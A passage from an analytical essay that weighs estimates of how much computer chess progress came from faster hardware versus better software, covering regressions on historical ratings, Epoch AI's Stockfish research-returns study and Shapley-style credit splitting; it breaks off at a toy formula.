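Programmers can also recover some of the lost computation without new hardware. On the same 16 processors, replacing principal variation splitting with Dynamic Tree Splitting made Cray Blitz 2.4 times as fast. An even larger gain came in the pen-and-paper game Sprouts. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) describes a new way to divide the search for a proof of which player can win. Its Sprouts program ran 208.6 times as fast on 1,024 cores as on one, compared with 21.3 times for the best earlier method.

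Improvements in parallel search are software gains, but they add no strength on a single processor, so rating lists that test engines on one core don't measure them. Testers who measure hardware by an engine's nodes per second credit some of these gains to the hardware, because a better parallel search raises that number by keeping the processors busier.

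## Statistical estimates from the historical record

Researchers have also tried to estimate hardware's share from the history of ratings since the 1950s, without running new matches. Grace judged that hardware had produced about half of the progress, while Neil Thompson of MIT and his colleagues concluded that computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in performance.

### Grace's subtraction

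Grace took the total gain in ratings, subtracted a rough estimate of the gain from faster computers, and attributed the rest to software. The ratings came from several sources covering overlapping periods. In a 1994 chart by L. Stephen Coles, the best programs gained about 40 points a year from 1960. The top programs on the Swedish SSDF list gained about 50 a year between 1985 and 2007. Grace settled on about 50 points a year over four decades.

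That estimate may be a little high for the longer run. According to *The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships*, the top program's rating rose from 1600 to almost 3600 in 52 years, or about 38 points a year.

To estimate the effect of hardware, Grace started from Belle's gain of about 200 Elo per ply, or 77 per doubling of speed. Grace also cites a rule of thumb from chess forums that doubling the processor's speed adds 60 points and doubling the number of processors adds 40. But Grace's breakdown of the average gain from SSDF's new computers in 2008 left only 0 to 30 points for the doubled clock speed, at most half of what the forum rule predicts.

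Grace gives no worked calculation for these figures, but hardware's share can be estimated from how quickly computers get faster. If they double in speed every two years and each doubling is worth 40 to 77 Elo, hardware adds 20 to 39 points a year, or 40 to 77 percent of the total yearly gain. If they double every 18 months, the range is 53 to 103 percent. "About half" is therefore a judgment within a very wide range, and Grace called the estimates very noisy.

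Levy and Newborn had reached a different conclusion in their 1991 book. They found that between 1978 and 1989, the best programs' ratings rose 200 points for each extra ply made possible by faster hardware, the full gain expected from Belle's experiments. Grace objected that this would imply roughly no software progress in eleven years. Most of the programs were also rated above 2000, where Belle had gained less from each ply.

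CCRL's ratings support Grace's objection. On equal hardware, the leading version of Komodo in 2013 was 256 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006. Grace warned that most of this gain came in one jump, so the same rate might not apply to earlier decades. Still, Grace thought it would be surprising if hardware had accounted for nearly all the earlier progress.

AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats Grace's broader finding that in several fields of computing, algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, which puts hardware's share at one-half to two-thirds. AI Impacts gives the figure "with low confidence" and says it has not recently examined the question carefully, so its page does not independently support Grace's finding.

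### A line through 31 programs

Thompson and colleagues collected ratings and search speeds from books, tournament reports and magazines, starting with Bernstein's program of 1957 and ending with Komodo 13.1 in 2019. They had both figures for 31 programs and fitted a straight line:

rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

The logarithm rises by one with each tenfold increase in speed, so each such increase is associated with 242 more Elo (standard error 16). The formula predicts a rating of about 1804 for a program that searches a thousand positions per second and about 2530 for one that searches a million.

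The line accounts for 88 percent of the variation in the programs' ratings (R² = 0.88). Thompson and colleagues attribute the other 12 percent to causes such as algorithmic improvement independent of computing power.

Yearly growth rates give a similar figure. Search speed grew by 38 percent a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. At 242 Elo per tenfold increase, that is worth about 34 Elo a year. Ratings rose by 37.6 Elo a year, so hardware would account for 90 percent of the gain and everything else for less than 4 Elo a year.

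The two percentages need not agree, though, because R² measures how closely the programs cluster around the fitted line, not how much of the rise came from hardware. In the same study's data for Go, a tenfold increase in computing power goes with 246 Elo, and computing power grew by 0.29 of a tenfold step a year. That would account for 71 of the 84 Elo that Go programs gained each year, or 85 percent, although the two growth rates cover different periods. The R² for Go is only 0.49.

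### Two trends that rise together

Computers became faster and programmers became more skilled over the same decades, but the equation for chess has a term for computing power and none for software. The 242 points therefore include any software progress that kept pace with hardware, and the remaining 12 percent can contain only software progress that did not.

In the study's separate regression on 43 programs, the year alone accounts for 88 percent of the variation in the logarithm of search speed. If faster computers had added nothing and better programming had raised ratings by exactly 37.6 points every year, ratings would rise in a straight line with the year. A regression of ratings on the logarithm of search speed would still have an R² of 0.88.

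A history with no hardware effect would also have produced almost the same slope that Thompson and colleagues found. Across these programs, a tenfold difference in speed goes with an average difference of 0.88/0.14, or about 6.3 years. At 37.6 Elo points a year, that comes to 236 Elo per tenfold increase in speed, compared with their 242. The match is only approximate because the samples of 31 and 43 programs are not identical.

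Hardware did have an effect, since engines play better when they get more time, but many combinations of hardware and software gains fit the line equally well. If a tenfold increase in speed is really worth h points and software adds s points a year on any computer, the regression will give a slope of about h + 6.3s. Every row of the table gives a slope of 242.

| True gain per tenfold speed | Software gain per year | Hardware gain per year | Hardware's share |
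|---|---|---|---|
| 242 | 0 | 33.9 | 100% |
| 200 | 6.7 | 28.0 | 81% |
| 121 | 19.2 | 16.9 | 47% |
| 0 | 38.5 | 0 | 0% |

One remedy is to add a term for the year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this for language models, with separate terms for training computation and release date, but cautions that the two are so strongly correlated that it is hard to say which contributed more. Chess would present the same problem. If the scatter around the line stayed the same, adding a year term would multiply the standard error of the hardware effect by 1/√(1 − 0.88), or 2.9, raising it from 16 to about 46. An estimate of 150 Elo per tenfold increase would then be compatible with a true effect of anywhere from about 60 to 240.

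To address the danger of correlating two rising trends, Thompson and colleagues compare changes instead of levels in an appendix, testing whether unusually large increases in speed go with unusually large gains in rating. The estimate for chess falls from 242 to 93 Elo per tenfold increase, with a standard error of 55. The lower estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the R² is 0.03. At 93 Elo, hardware would account for about 13 points a year, or 35 percent of the total gain.

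But 93 is not a reliable replacement for 242. According to the study, this test looks for an immediate effect, whereas programmers may need time to make full use of a new computer. Mistakes in the recorded speeds also distort the results more when the analysis uses only changes. The table lists 82 observations for chess, although the main regression had 31. It also gives a typical error of 1,767 Elo, about three-quarters of the entire rise since 1957, so the test provides little support for any particular value.

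### What the regression measures

Positions per second depend on the program as well as the computer. For example, partial updates of the neural network make Stockfish 1.85 times as fast on the same machine. This software improvement appears on the fitted line as about 65 Elo from extra computing power. Bitboards and better parallel search also increase positions per second without any change in hardware.

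A more elaborate evaluation has the opposite effect. AlphaZero searched about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, so the line places it 726 Elo below Stockfish, yet it easily won their 1,000-game match. Thompson and colleagues mention AlphaZero as an exception that puts more work into evaluation than into depth. Smaller differences of this kind affect every comparison between a fast, simple program and a slower one with more chess knowledge.

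Good programs also tend to get good hardware. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that estimates for language models will be biased if developers choose how much computation to use partly on the basis of how good their algorithm is and the data do not record that quality. In chess, IBM recruited Deep Thought's builders and paid for a far faster machine after the original had beaten a grandmaster, and SSDF gave its faster PCs to the programs it expected to be strongest. In such cases, a regression attributes some of the effect of better software to the hardware.

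The ratings come from two scales. Those up to 2006 are based on games against humans, and later ones on the World Computer Chess Championship, where engines play each other. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), which tests chess engines written by AI, notes that ratings from such separate groups of players are not directly comparable. Thompson and colleagues nevertheless subtract Carlsen's peak of 2882 from Stockfish's 3547 and describe the engine as 665 points better.

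If the later ratings are 200 points too high relative to the earlier ones, the slope could be too steep by roughly 25 Elo per tenfold increase in speed, because the speeds span about eight tenfold steps. The early ratings are also uncertain. Regan used the quality of Belle's moves at the 1983 US Open to estimate its rating at 2180, with a margin of error of 300 points.

Thompson and colleagues also fitted a version that uses the logarithm of the rating. It gives an exponent of 0.05, so doubling computing power would raise a rating by about 3.5 percent. This percentage is hard to interpret because only differences between Elo ratings have meaning, and adding 1,000 points to every rating would change it.

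### The argument from experiments

Thompson and colleagues accept that a correlation between two trends would not normally establish a cause, but they argue that engineers have already established this one by experiment. Weather forecasters, for instance, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast. Thompson and colleagues also note that organizations spent far more on computers over the years. If extra computing power had not helped, these organizations could have bought newer machines without spending more.

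Many chess experiments of this kind have shown conclusively that more computation improves play. The regression's slope of 242 Elo per tenfold increase is plausible as a pure hardware effect, since it equals 73 Elo per doubling, close to what Belle gained. But gains in self-play vary greatly with speed and tend to exceed gains against other opponents. The experiments therefore show that hardware caused some of the rise, but do not confirm that it caused the full 242 points per tenfold increase.

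The argument from spending is weaker for chess after 1997, as Thompson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The computers used for chess became cheaper after Deep Blue, so developers may have checked less carefully whether extra computing power was worth the money. The championship report describes the same change. Before 1997, the rules set no limit on hardware and teams competed with ever faster machines. Afterward, the laptop became the most common platform, programmers concentrated on better algorithms, and the top ratings soon passed Deep Blue's.

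Deep Blue's speed was far above the trend for its date, so comparing it with a PC program from the same year removes much of the effect of time. It searched 600 to 1,400 times as many positions per second as the fastest PC program of 1997, a difference of 2.8 to 3.1 tenfold increases. Deep Blue performed at about 2875 against Kasparov, while HIARCS led the Swedish (SSDF) rating list with 2418, or 2318 after SSDF's later correction. If HIARCS was about as fast as its fastest rivals, the gap of 457 to 557 points implies a gain of 145 to 200 Elo per tenfold increase in speed.

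With those values, hardware accounts for 57 to 81 percent of the yearly gain under the table's formula. This check is rough because Deep Blue's rating comes from only six games, and that uncertainty could move the estimate up or down by about 50 Elo per tenfold increase. Deep Blue's chips also evaluated positions in more detail than a PC program could, so part of its lead came from chess knowledge rather than the number of positions it searched.

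### Why one history gives both half and 88 percent

If hardware accounted for 90 percent of the progress, software contributed only 3.7 Elo a year, or about 230 points from 1957 to 2019. The leading engines gained more than that on CCRL's equal hardware in the seven years to 2013 alone. Rating gaps may be almost twice as large when engines play each other as when they play humans, but even half of the CCRL gain is about five times what seven years at 3.7 points a year would give. Hardware therefore cannot have been responsible for 90 percent of the progress if software includes everything that makes an engine stronger on the same computer.

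The announcement of Grace's report defines algorithmic progress as improvement on equal hardware. Thompson and colleagues credit half or more of all improvement to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". If programmers rewrote a search to exploit a faster processor, the gain would count as software under Grace's definition as long as the new search also played better on equal hardware, but Thompson and colleagues would include it with computing power. MIT News reported in 2022 that computing power could explain between 49 and 94 percent of the improvements, without mentioning those algorithm changes.

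Grace's method has the opposite weakness. It attributes to software whatever is left after the subtraction, so any error in the value of a doubling changes software's share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this approach to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that labor and capital do not explain. It warns that such a residual can mislead when new algorithms help mainly at large scale, because progress might stall if computing power stopped growing.

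*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that growing computation may explain many gains in language models that earlier studies attributed to a steady flow of new ideas. Some of the half of chess progress that Grace attributed to software may likewise have depended on faster computers, and neither a subtraction nor a regression on past ratings can show how much.

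## How much research effort has bought in Stockfish

Chess software improves through the work of programmers and their computers. Erdil and two colleagues at the research group Epoch AI used Stockfish's public records to estimate how much progress additional effort brings. They examined how quickly research makes the engine more efficient and whether improvements become harder to find as it gets better, but they did not compare software with hardware.

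### The Jones equation

The study borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the engine's efficiency, which doubles when the engine needs half as much computation to play equally well. I is the research effort at a given time, and the constant θ sets the overall pace.

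The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when effort increases. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, for example because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements. If β is positive, each further 1 percent gain in efficiency takes more effort than the last.

The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If effort keeps growing at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. With r = 0.5, for example, a hundredfold increase in effort eventually brings a tenfold increase in efficiency.

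### From ratings and test counts to r

Erdil and colleagues took the Elo gains from the developers' progress matches and converted them into efficiency with the formula

efficiency factor = exp(Elo gain / 142.987)

so a gain of 99 Elo counts as a doubling. For effort, they used the number of tests completed each day on the volunteer network Fishtest.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 2.4, but this shortcut can mislead unless both quantities have grown steadily for a long time. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted the equation to 255 measurements of efficiency, with a random term to account for luck.

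| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.39 | 0.08 | Twice as many tests speed up progress by 31 percent |
| β | 0.48 | 0.07 | Twice the efficiency slows progress by 28 percent |
| r | 0.83 | 0.15 | Twice the effort eventually multiplies efficiency by 1.8 |

By these estimates, the developers need about 2.3 times as many tests per day after each doubling of efficiency to keep improving at the same rate. If tests keep growing by 23 percent a year, efficiency should eventually grow by only about 19 percent a year. In the fitted model, the observed efficiency growth of 55 percent a year was temporary because improvements were still fairly easy to find, so the shortcut is wrong to treat that rate as permanent.

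Two trends rising together are less of a problem here than in the regressions on chess history. In American data on research and productivity, effort and output are so closely correlated that 66 yearly observations provide about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent ones would. Stockfish's tests and efficiency are much less closely correlated. If tests had no effect on progress, including them would improve the fit this much by chance only about 0.4 percent of the time.

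Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the data and used it to predict the rest. The actual results were about 16 times as likely under the model that included research effort as under one that left it out. They regard this as weaker evidence than they would like, and a different model could overturn it.

### Why the threshold is one

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why it matters whether r is above or below 1. Suppose a program does all the research needed to improve itself, on a fixed set of computers. When its efficiency doubles, the same computers do twice as much research, so I grows in proportion to A. A's growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

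If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and each improvement speeds up the next. In the equation, efficiency then becomes infinite after a finite time. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

Stockfish does not write its own patches, so for chess this is only a thought experiment. With Stockfish's values, λ − β is −0.084, which is below the threshold, but growth would slow only gradually. Each doubling of efficiency would slow it by about 6 percent, and after ten doublings the next would take about 1.8 times as long as the first.

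The estimate of 0.83 is a little more than one standard error below 1. The 95 percent range runs from roughly 0.53 to 1.12, so the true value for chess could be on either side of the threshold of 1. Epoch AI calls the result weak evidence against runaway growth. The range is also reliable only if the measures of efficiency and effort are accurate, and both are doubtful.

### How much Elo a doubling is worth

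The study uses the constant 142.987 on the advice of a major Stockfish contributor. *Useful data* reports that copies of Stockfish with speed-ups of 4, 8 and 16 percent gained 4.67, 12.20 and 20.85 Elo in one-minute games, and a least-squares fit of these gains to the logarithm of the speed-up gives exactly this constant. The study thus applies a rule based on speed-ups of at most 16 percent to ten years of progress, over which efficiency grew at least eightyfold by the same rule.

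An error in the constant also affects r. If a doubling is worth more Elo than assumed, the same rating history contains fewer doublings, so each must have slowed research more. This raises β and lowers r in proportion. The table shows r recalculated with other measurements of the Elo value of a doubling.

| Measurement | Elo per doubling | r |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-ups of 4 to 16 percent, one-minute games (used in the study) | 99 | 0.83 |
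| Speed-ups of 2 to 16 percent, ten-second games | 146 | 0.56 |
| Eight times as much time, one-minute games | 73 | 1.13 |
| Stockfish 3 given enough time to equal Stockfish 13 | 126 | 0.65 |
| Stockfish 14 given enough time to equal Stockfish 17, one-minute games | 41 | 2.0 |

The estimate crosses the threshold when a doubling is worth less than 82 Elo, a value well within the range of these measurements. The last two rows divide the rating gap between two versions by the number of doublings that closed it. Each row covers only part of Stockfish's history, but they suggest that no single constant fits the whole period.

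In five-second games, 20 percent more time added about 38 Elo to Stockfish 7 on two sets of openings but only about 25 to Stockfish 15. Another series of matches on the same page shows hardly any decline. If the value of extra time did fall, a fixed constant understates the efficiency gained in later years. That would exaggerate how quickly research became harder and make the estimate of r too low.

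Self-play, on the other hand, tends to exaggerate progress, which biases r upward. The speed-up tests are also self-play, so some of the exaggeration cancels out, but probably not all of it. Stockfish 13's lead over Stockfish 3 is 631 Elo in the developers' matches but 379 on CCRL's list. If all gains shrank by the same proportion and a doubling were still worth 99 Elo, r would be only 0.50.

### What a count of tests measures

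By June 2026, Fishtest had used more than 20,200 years of processor time to play over 10 billion games, according to Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*. That is about a minute per game. The number of tests therefore measures computation at least as much as programmers' thinking.

Fishtest shortens its games on faster computers, so a volunteer with a faster computer completes more tests even if the number of ideas stays the same. Computer speed that doubles every two years grows by 41 percent a year, so better hardware alone could explain the 23 percent annual growth in what the study counts as research effort.

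If ideas are the scarcer input, r could be much higher. Suppose the programmers' effort rose and fell with the number of tests but grew only half as fast. The same progress would then have come from a smaller increase in effort, so λ and r would both double, and r would be 1.65.

The count also gives every test the same weight, whether it takes thousands of games or hundreds of thousands. It leaves out the computation used to train Stockfish's networks and to produce the Leela data for that training, as well as work on other engines that Stockfish later borrowed. Erdil and colleagues mention the number of researchers working on game-playing programs worldwide as a possible broader measure. They note that narrow measures in a young field often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base.

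Testing and progress may also affect each other. Volunteers may donate more computer time when the engine is improving quickly, which would make tests look more productive than they are. If developers instead test most when progress is slow, tests would look less productive than they are. Economists would look for something that affected progress only by changing the number of tests, but Erdil and colleagues found nothing suitable.

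Stockfish gained 120 Elo in the year after Fishtest launched, compared with the 63 to 79 Elo a year that 55 percent growth represents (the lower figure assumes yearly compounding and the higher assumes continuous growth). This suggests that more testing helped a great deal. However, Fishtest also changed how the developers decided which patches to accept, so the gain did not come only from the number of tests.

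### One large jump

The adoption of the NNUE network in 2020 strongly affects the estimate. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) lists a reported gain of about 130 Elo for Stockfish 12, compared with 45 to 50 for each of the three releases before it. By the study's formula, 130 Elo is a 2.5-fold increase in efficiency, and it came within eight months of the previous release. The idea came from shogi, so a burst of testing cannot explain the gain.

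Erdil and colleagues allowed for jumps like the one from NNUE with a random term that can produce rare, very large gains. The model in effect treats NNUE as good luck. They included 2020 in the 80 percent of the data used for fitting because a model fitted only to earlier years hardly allowed for jumps. Even with 2020 included, simulations of the fitted model seldom produced another jump as large. One event is weak evidence of how often such events happen, and the standard error of 0.15 is only as reliable as the model's treatment of that jump.

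NNUE also conflicts with the equation in a more basic way. With β above zero, a more efficient engine should be harder to improve, but switching to NNUE made new search improvements easy to find. The difficulty seems to depend partly on how thoroughly programmers have explored the current design, so a new design can make progress easier again.

### Later work

Several later analyses have reused the study's results without re-estimating them for chess. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites the study for returns of about 1.25 across software fields and names chess as an example. That figure is nearly three standard errors above the study's chess estimate. The study's median estimates for four other fields are also higher than its chess estimate, ranging from 1.08 for linear programming to 3.54 for programs that solve logic problems, but each is based on a single average growth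 rate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also draws heavily on the group's 2024 estimates, so neither work independently supports them.

Anson Ho, one of the study's three authors, returned to the question with Parker Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They made new estimates for three areas of AI, but not for chess, and criticized the Jones equation. The equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress within minutes. They also pointed out that experiments need computers. If computing makes up two-thirds of the research input and stays fixed, the effective value of r falls to a third of the original estimate.

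This objection is especially serious for Stockfish because the study measures effort in test games. A more efficient engine does not let the same computers play more games of a fixed length. On fixed hardware, the number of tests would therefore stay about the same, and the feedback that makes r = 1 a threshold would hardly begin.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) models technical progress as the product of computing resources and labor, raised to the powers 0.20 and 0.80. Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from the share of research organizations' output that goes to wages, and fitted only the overall level to the data. For chess ratings, the model has an R² of 0.79 over 22 observations. But its inputs are computing equipment and computing jobs in the whole United States, so we can learn little from the fit about the work of chess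 programmers. This is also another case where the inputs and the ratings both rise over time.

Stockfish's newer releases allow a rough check of the predicted slowdown. Versions 17, 18 and 19 added up to 136 Elo between June 2023 and September 2026, or about 42 a year, clearly less than the earlier average of 63 to 79. Measured in computation, though, progress had not slowed by 2024. In one-minute games, Stockfish 14 needs 16 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to match it, which means that efficiency doubled every nine or ten months between the two releases. In ten-second games it needs six times as much, which means a doubling about every 15 months. Even this slower rate is at least as fast as the study's 55 percent a year.

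## Whether the gains can be split between hardware and software

Estimates of hardware's contribution to chess progress vary widely. In one of hippke's matches, hardware accounted for 23 percent of a rating gain. In the regression by Thompson and colleagues, computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in ratings. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites Adamczewski's estimate that hardware mattered about twice as much as software.

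Better testing would settle some of this disagreement. But the split would remain uncertain even if every rating were exact, because the rating gain from a better engine depends on the speed of the computer, and vice versa.

### A worked example

Suppose testers rate an old engine and a new engine, each on an old computer and a new one. The ratings in this table are invented round numbers.

| | Old computer | New computer | Gain from the new computer |
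|---|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 2400 | 2800 | 400 |
| New engine | 2900 | 3500 | 600 |
| Gain from the new engine | 500 | 700 | |

The total gain is 1,100 points. Moving the old engine to the new computer adds 400 points, and switching to the new engine then adds 700. Switching engines first adds 500, and moving to the new computer then adds 600. Hardware's share is 36 percent in the first order and 55 percent in the second, and the four ratings give no reason to prefer either order.

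Separately, the new computer and the new engine would add 400 and 500 points, or 900 in total. Together they add 1,100. The extra 200 points are called the interaction:

3500 − 2800 − 2900 + 2400 = 200

Rating points that come from the interaction between hardware and software appear only when the new engine runs on the new computer, so they belong no more to hardware than to software. A historical record usually contains only the old engine on the old computer and the new engine on the new one. Measuring the interaction also requires testing the old engine on the new computer and the new engine on the old one.

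### Averaging over the orders

One way to get a single answer is to average the results from every possible order. This is the Shapley rule, which game theory uses to divide a group's winnings among its members. In the example, hardware gets the average of 400 and 600 points, which is 500, and software gets the average of 700 and 500, which is 600, so the interaction is split equally between them.

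Erdil and Besiroglu used the rule to divide progress in image recognition among computation, data and algorithms, which can be substituted in six orders. They chose it because the shares add up to the total, it treats the factors symmetrically, and it is the only rule with a certain set of such properties. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies the rule to language models.

The Shapley rule is a convention for sharing credit, and no chess match could show that half is the correct share of the interaction. The result also depends on how many factors the analyst counts. Suppose the new engine combines a new search worth 300 points with a new evaluation worth 200, and the extra 200 points appear only when both run on the new computer. With three factors instead of two, each gets a third of the interaction, so hardware's credit falls from 500 points to 467 even though the ratings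 are unchanged.

### The case for splitting anyway

The order affects only whether the interaction is credited to hardware or to software. In the example, hardware's share is between 36 and 55 percent under either order or their average, which rules out the claim that faster computers produced nearly all the gain. If the interaction is small compared with the total, the choice of rule hardly changes the shares.

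Measuring progress in small steps also reduces the uncertainty. Suppose the computer and the engine in the example improve together in ten equal steps, and the interaction builds up smoothly. Crediting the computer first at every step gives hardware 490 points, and crediting the engine first gives it 510, a difference of 20 points instead of 200.

The answer then depends on the order in which faster computers and better programs arrived. If all the faster computers had arrived before any of the better programs, hardware would get 400 points again. Using the actual order is reasonable, since there was only one. But this would require testers to have run both old and new engines on both old and new computers each year, and even SSDF's unusually good record of 2008 lacks one of the four combinations.

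Researchers have made clean comparisons in other fields. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a study in which Koch and colleagues tested programs that solve optimization problems, running new solvers on old computers and old solvers on new ones. They found that computers had become about 20 times faster, and that better algorithms added a factor of about nine for linear programs and about 50 for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. A solver's progress can be measured by the time it needs to finish a fixed task, but a chess engine has no such task because its opponents keep improving.

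### Where the interaction comes from

Newer engines can get much more from extra speed. In John Kominek's tests, the largest gain from doubling the nodes was about three times as large for Stockfish 16 as for Stockfish 1.31.

Part of the reason is that some techniques need a deep search. Stockfish's 2025 source code tests for singular extensions only when at least five to seven plies remain to be searched, and it double-checks the result of a null move only when at least 16 remain. Phoenix Chess, the hobby program for the TI-99/4A, can't search beyond 5 plies because it runs out of memory, so neither technique would come into use.

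Other techniques work at any depth but need different settings at different depths. Comments in the same source code mark several settings whose best value changes with the thinking time. The developers tune these for games with at least 180 seconds plus 1.8 seconds per move. One of them controls how much the engine reduces the search depth for moves in positions that an earlier search placed on a main line. According to the comments, small or even negative values are better in short games and larger values in long games. Settings tuned for a fast computer can therefore work badly on a slow one.

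Hardware improvements also interact with each other, because a faster processor helps more in a computer that has more memory. Stockfish's FAQ recommends a hash table of 16 megabytes for a 10-second game, 64 for a one-minute game and 192 for a three-minute game. In the tests on the *Useful data* page, a 16-megabyte table was enough for Stockfish 15.1 in one-minute games but lowered its rating by 21 Elo in four-minute games. A faster processor increases the need for memory as a longer game does, since both let the engine search more positions.

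In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke puts the size of the seven-piece endgame tables at 140 terabytes and estimates that they add about 50 Elo. Czub argues that new kinds of storage mattered as well as speed, because large opening books needed floppy disks or hard disks instead of tape, and endgame tables needed CDs and hard disks.

Some methods also suit particular processors. A 64-bit processor can combine two bitboards with one instruction, but a 16-bit processor needs at least four and an 8-bit processor at least eight. Phoenix Chess shows that bitboards can work on a 16-bit machine, but they lose much of their advantage there.

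NNUE depends on vector instructions, which apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Stockfish's developers measured the speed of their first networks with a version built for AVX2, whose instructions can add sixteen 16-bit numbers in one step. The network's first layer consists largely of such additions. An original Pentium has no vector instructions, so it would have to add the numbers one by one. A network that strengthens the engine on a modern processor could therefore weaken it on a Pentium by slowing the search too much.

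### Computation spent before the game

The two-by-two example counts only the computers used for playing. Developers also use computers to test, tune and train an engine, which makes it stronger on every machine that later runs it.

By the release of Stockfish 16 in 2023, Fishtest could run on tens of thousands of processor cores. The Chessprogramming wiki credits part of the progress in Stockfish 14 to a training program that used graphics cards and to billions of positions from the Leela project. Stockfish doesn't need a graphics card to play, so in a match on an ordinary processor, the benefit of those cards counts as a software gain.

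Suppose the new engine in the example would have reached only 2700 on the old computer, instead of 2900, if its developers had tuned it on machines from the old period. Modern development compute would then account for 200 of the 500 points that the example credits to software. A participant in Czub's forum thread suggested using a modern computer to emulate an engine from the early 1990s, about a thousand times faster than the original machine ran it, and to test new values for its evaluation. The participant guessed that this might add 100 Elo. The engine would still run the same code on the same old machine, with only the evaluation values changed.

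Search results can also be stored for later use. The developers of Stockfish 17 describe ChessDB, an online database for which hundreds of processor cores ran Stockfish continuously for a year and a half. It holds more than 45 billion analyzed positions. A player who looks up a position gets the result of a long search without running it.

Go is a more extreme example. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* pointed out that the neural network engine KataGo is rated about 2300 on an online Go server with one processor core and almost no search. Older Go engines could not reach that level even on large clusters. Nearly all the computation behind KataGo's play on that core took place during training.

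Christiano excluded such stored knowledge from his proposed matches because including it could greatly overstate what human research achieves. That is a good reason for predicting what more programmers would accomplish, but someone who only wants to know which engine plays better on a given laptop has no reason to exclude stored knowledge.

### Adaptation

Christiano separated adaptation from the rest of software progress. Adaptation covers changes to a program that help mainly because computers have become more powerful. He separated it because he wanted to predict what heavy investment in software would achieve, and adaptation might stop if computers stopped improving, no matter how many programmers were working.

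Erdil and Besiroglu explain the idea with a comparison from the theory of algorithms. Suppose one method needs 100 × N steps to process N items and another needs N². For 10 items, the first takes 1,000 steps and the second takes 100. For 10,000 items, the first takes 1 million and the second takes 100 million. A programmer whose computer can handle only 10 items should use the N² method, even if the other is already well known. Once computers can handle 10,000 items and programmers switch, measurements at that scale show a hundredfold gain in efficiency from a method that was known all along. The long delay between the first discussions of bitboards and their general use on 64-bit processors fits this pattern.

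In the two-by-two example, the new engine gains 500 points over the old one on the old computer and 700 on the new computer. The extra 200 points only approximately measure adaptation. If an engine written specially for the old computer reached 3000 there, general software progress would account for 600 of the 700 points, leaving at most 100 for adaptation.

Some of the interaction may not be adaptation. A modern engine searches a narrow tree, so each doubling of speed lets it look several plies deeper, while Belle gained less than half a ply. Programmers in the 1980s would also have wanted a narrow tree if they had known how to get one safely. The narrow tree was a general improvement, even though it became more valuable as computers got faster.

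### Elo points or computation

The split can also change if the same results are measured in computation instead of Elo. Suppose the new computer in the example is 256 times as fast as the old one, or eight doublings of speed. The old engine then gains an average of 50 Elo per doubling, and the new engine gains 75.

The new engine on the old computer is 500 points above the old standard of 2400. It would still reach 2400 with 6.7 fewer hardware doublings (500/75), so the software gain is equivalent to a factor of about 100 in hardware. The old engine on the new computer is 700 points below the new standard of 3500. It would need 14 more doublings (700/50) to reach 3500, so by this measure the software gain is equivalent to a factor of about 16,000. Hardware accounts for 8 of 14.7 doublings at the old standard (55 percent) and 8 of 22 at the new one (36 percent).

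These percentages match the two answers in Elo only because each engine's gain per doubling stays constant. If the old engine gained 25 Elo per doubling above 2800, it would need 28 further doublings to reach 3500, and hardware's share would fall to 22 percent. If its rating leveled off below 3500, no computer would be fast enough to bring it to that level, and software would appear to account for the entire gain, even though the new computer still adds 400 to 600 points.

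The choice of reference strength also has a large effect in real data. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the estimated pace of algorithmic progress in image recognition could vary about tenfold between easy and difficult standards.

Whether the interaction between hardware and software is positive or negative can depend on the unit of measurement. The table uses data from the *Useful data* page to show Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 when both have equal time. The longer games approximate play on a computer six times as fast.

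| Measure of the lead | 10 seconds + 0.1 per move | 60 seconds + 0.6 per move |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, balanced openings | 108 | 72 |
| Elo, lopsided openings | 165 | 164 |
| Pair score, balanced openings | 155 | 205 |
| Pair score, lopsided openings | 185 | 221 |
| Extra time Stockfish 14 needs to catch up | about 6 times | about 16 times |

The newer engine's Elo lead in games from balanced openings shrinks as thinking time grows, probably because of draws. The interaction between hardware and software is therefore negative on this measure. It is close to zero in games from lopsided openings, and positive when the lead is measured by pair score or in computation.

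The effect is larger between more distant versions. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18 above Stockfish 9 by 470 points at its short time limit, 338 at its long one and 268 at its longest. The interaction between the shortest and longest limits is −202 points, about the same size as in the invented example but opposite in sign. When the interaction is negative, a factor gets more credit if it is counted first.

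### A toy model

A simple formula shows how much the unit matters even without any interaction in Elo:

Elo = log(log(compute)) + time

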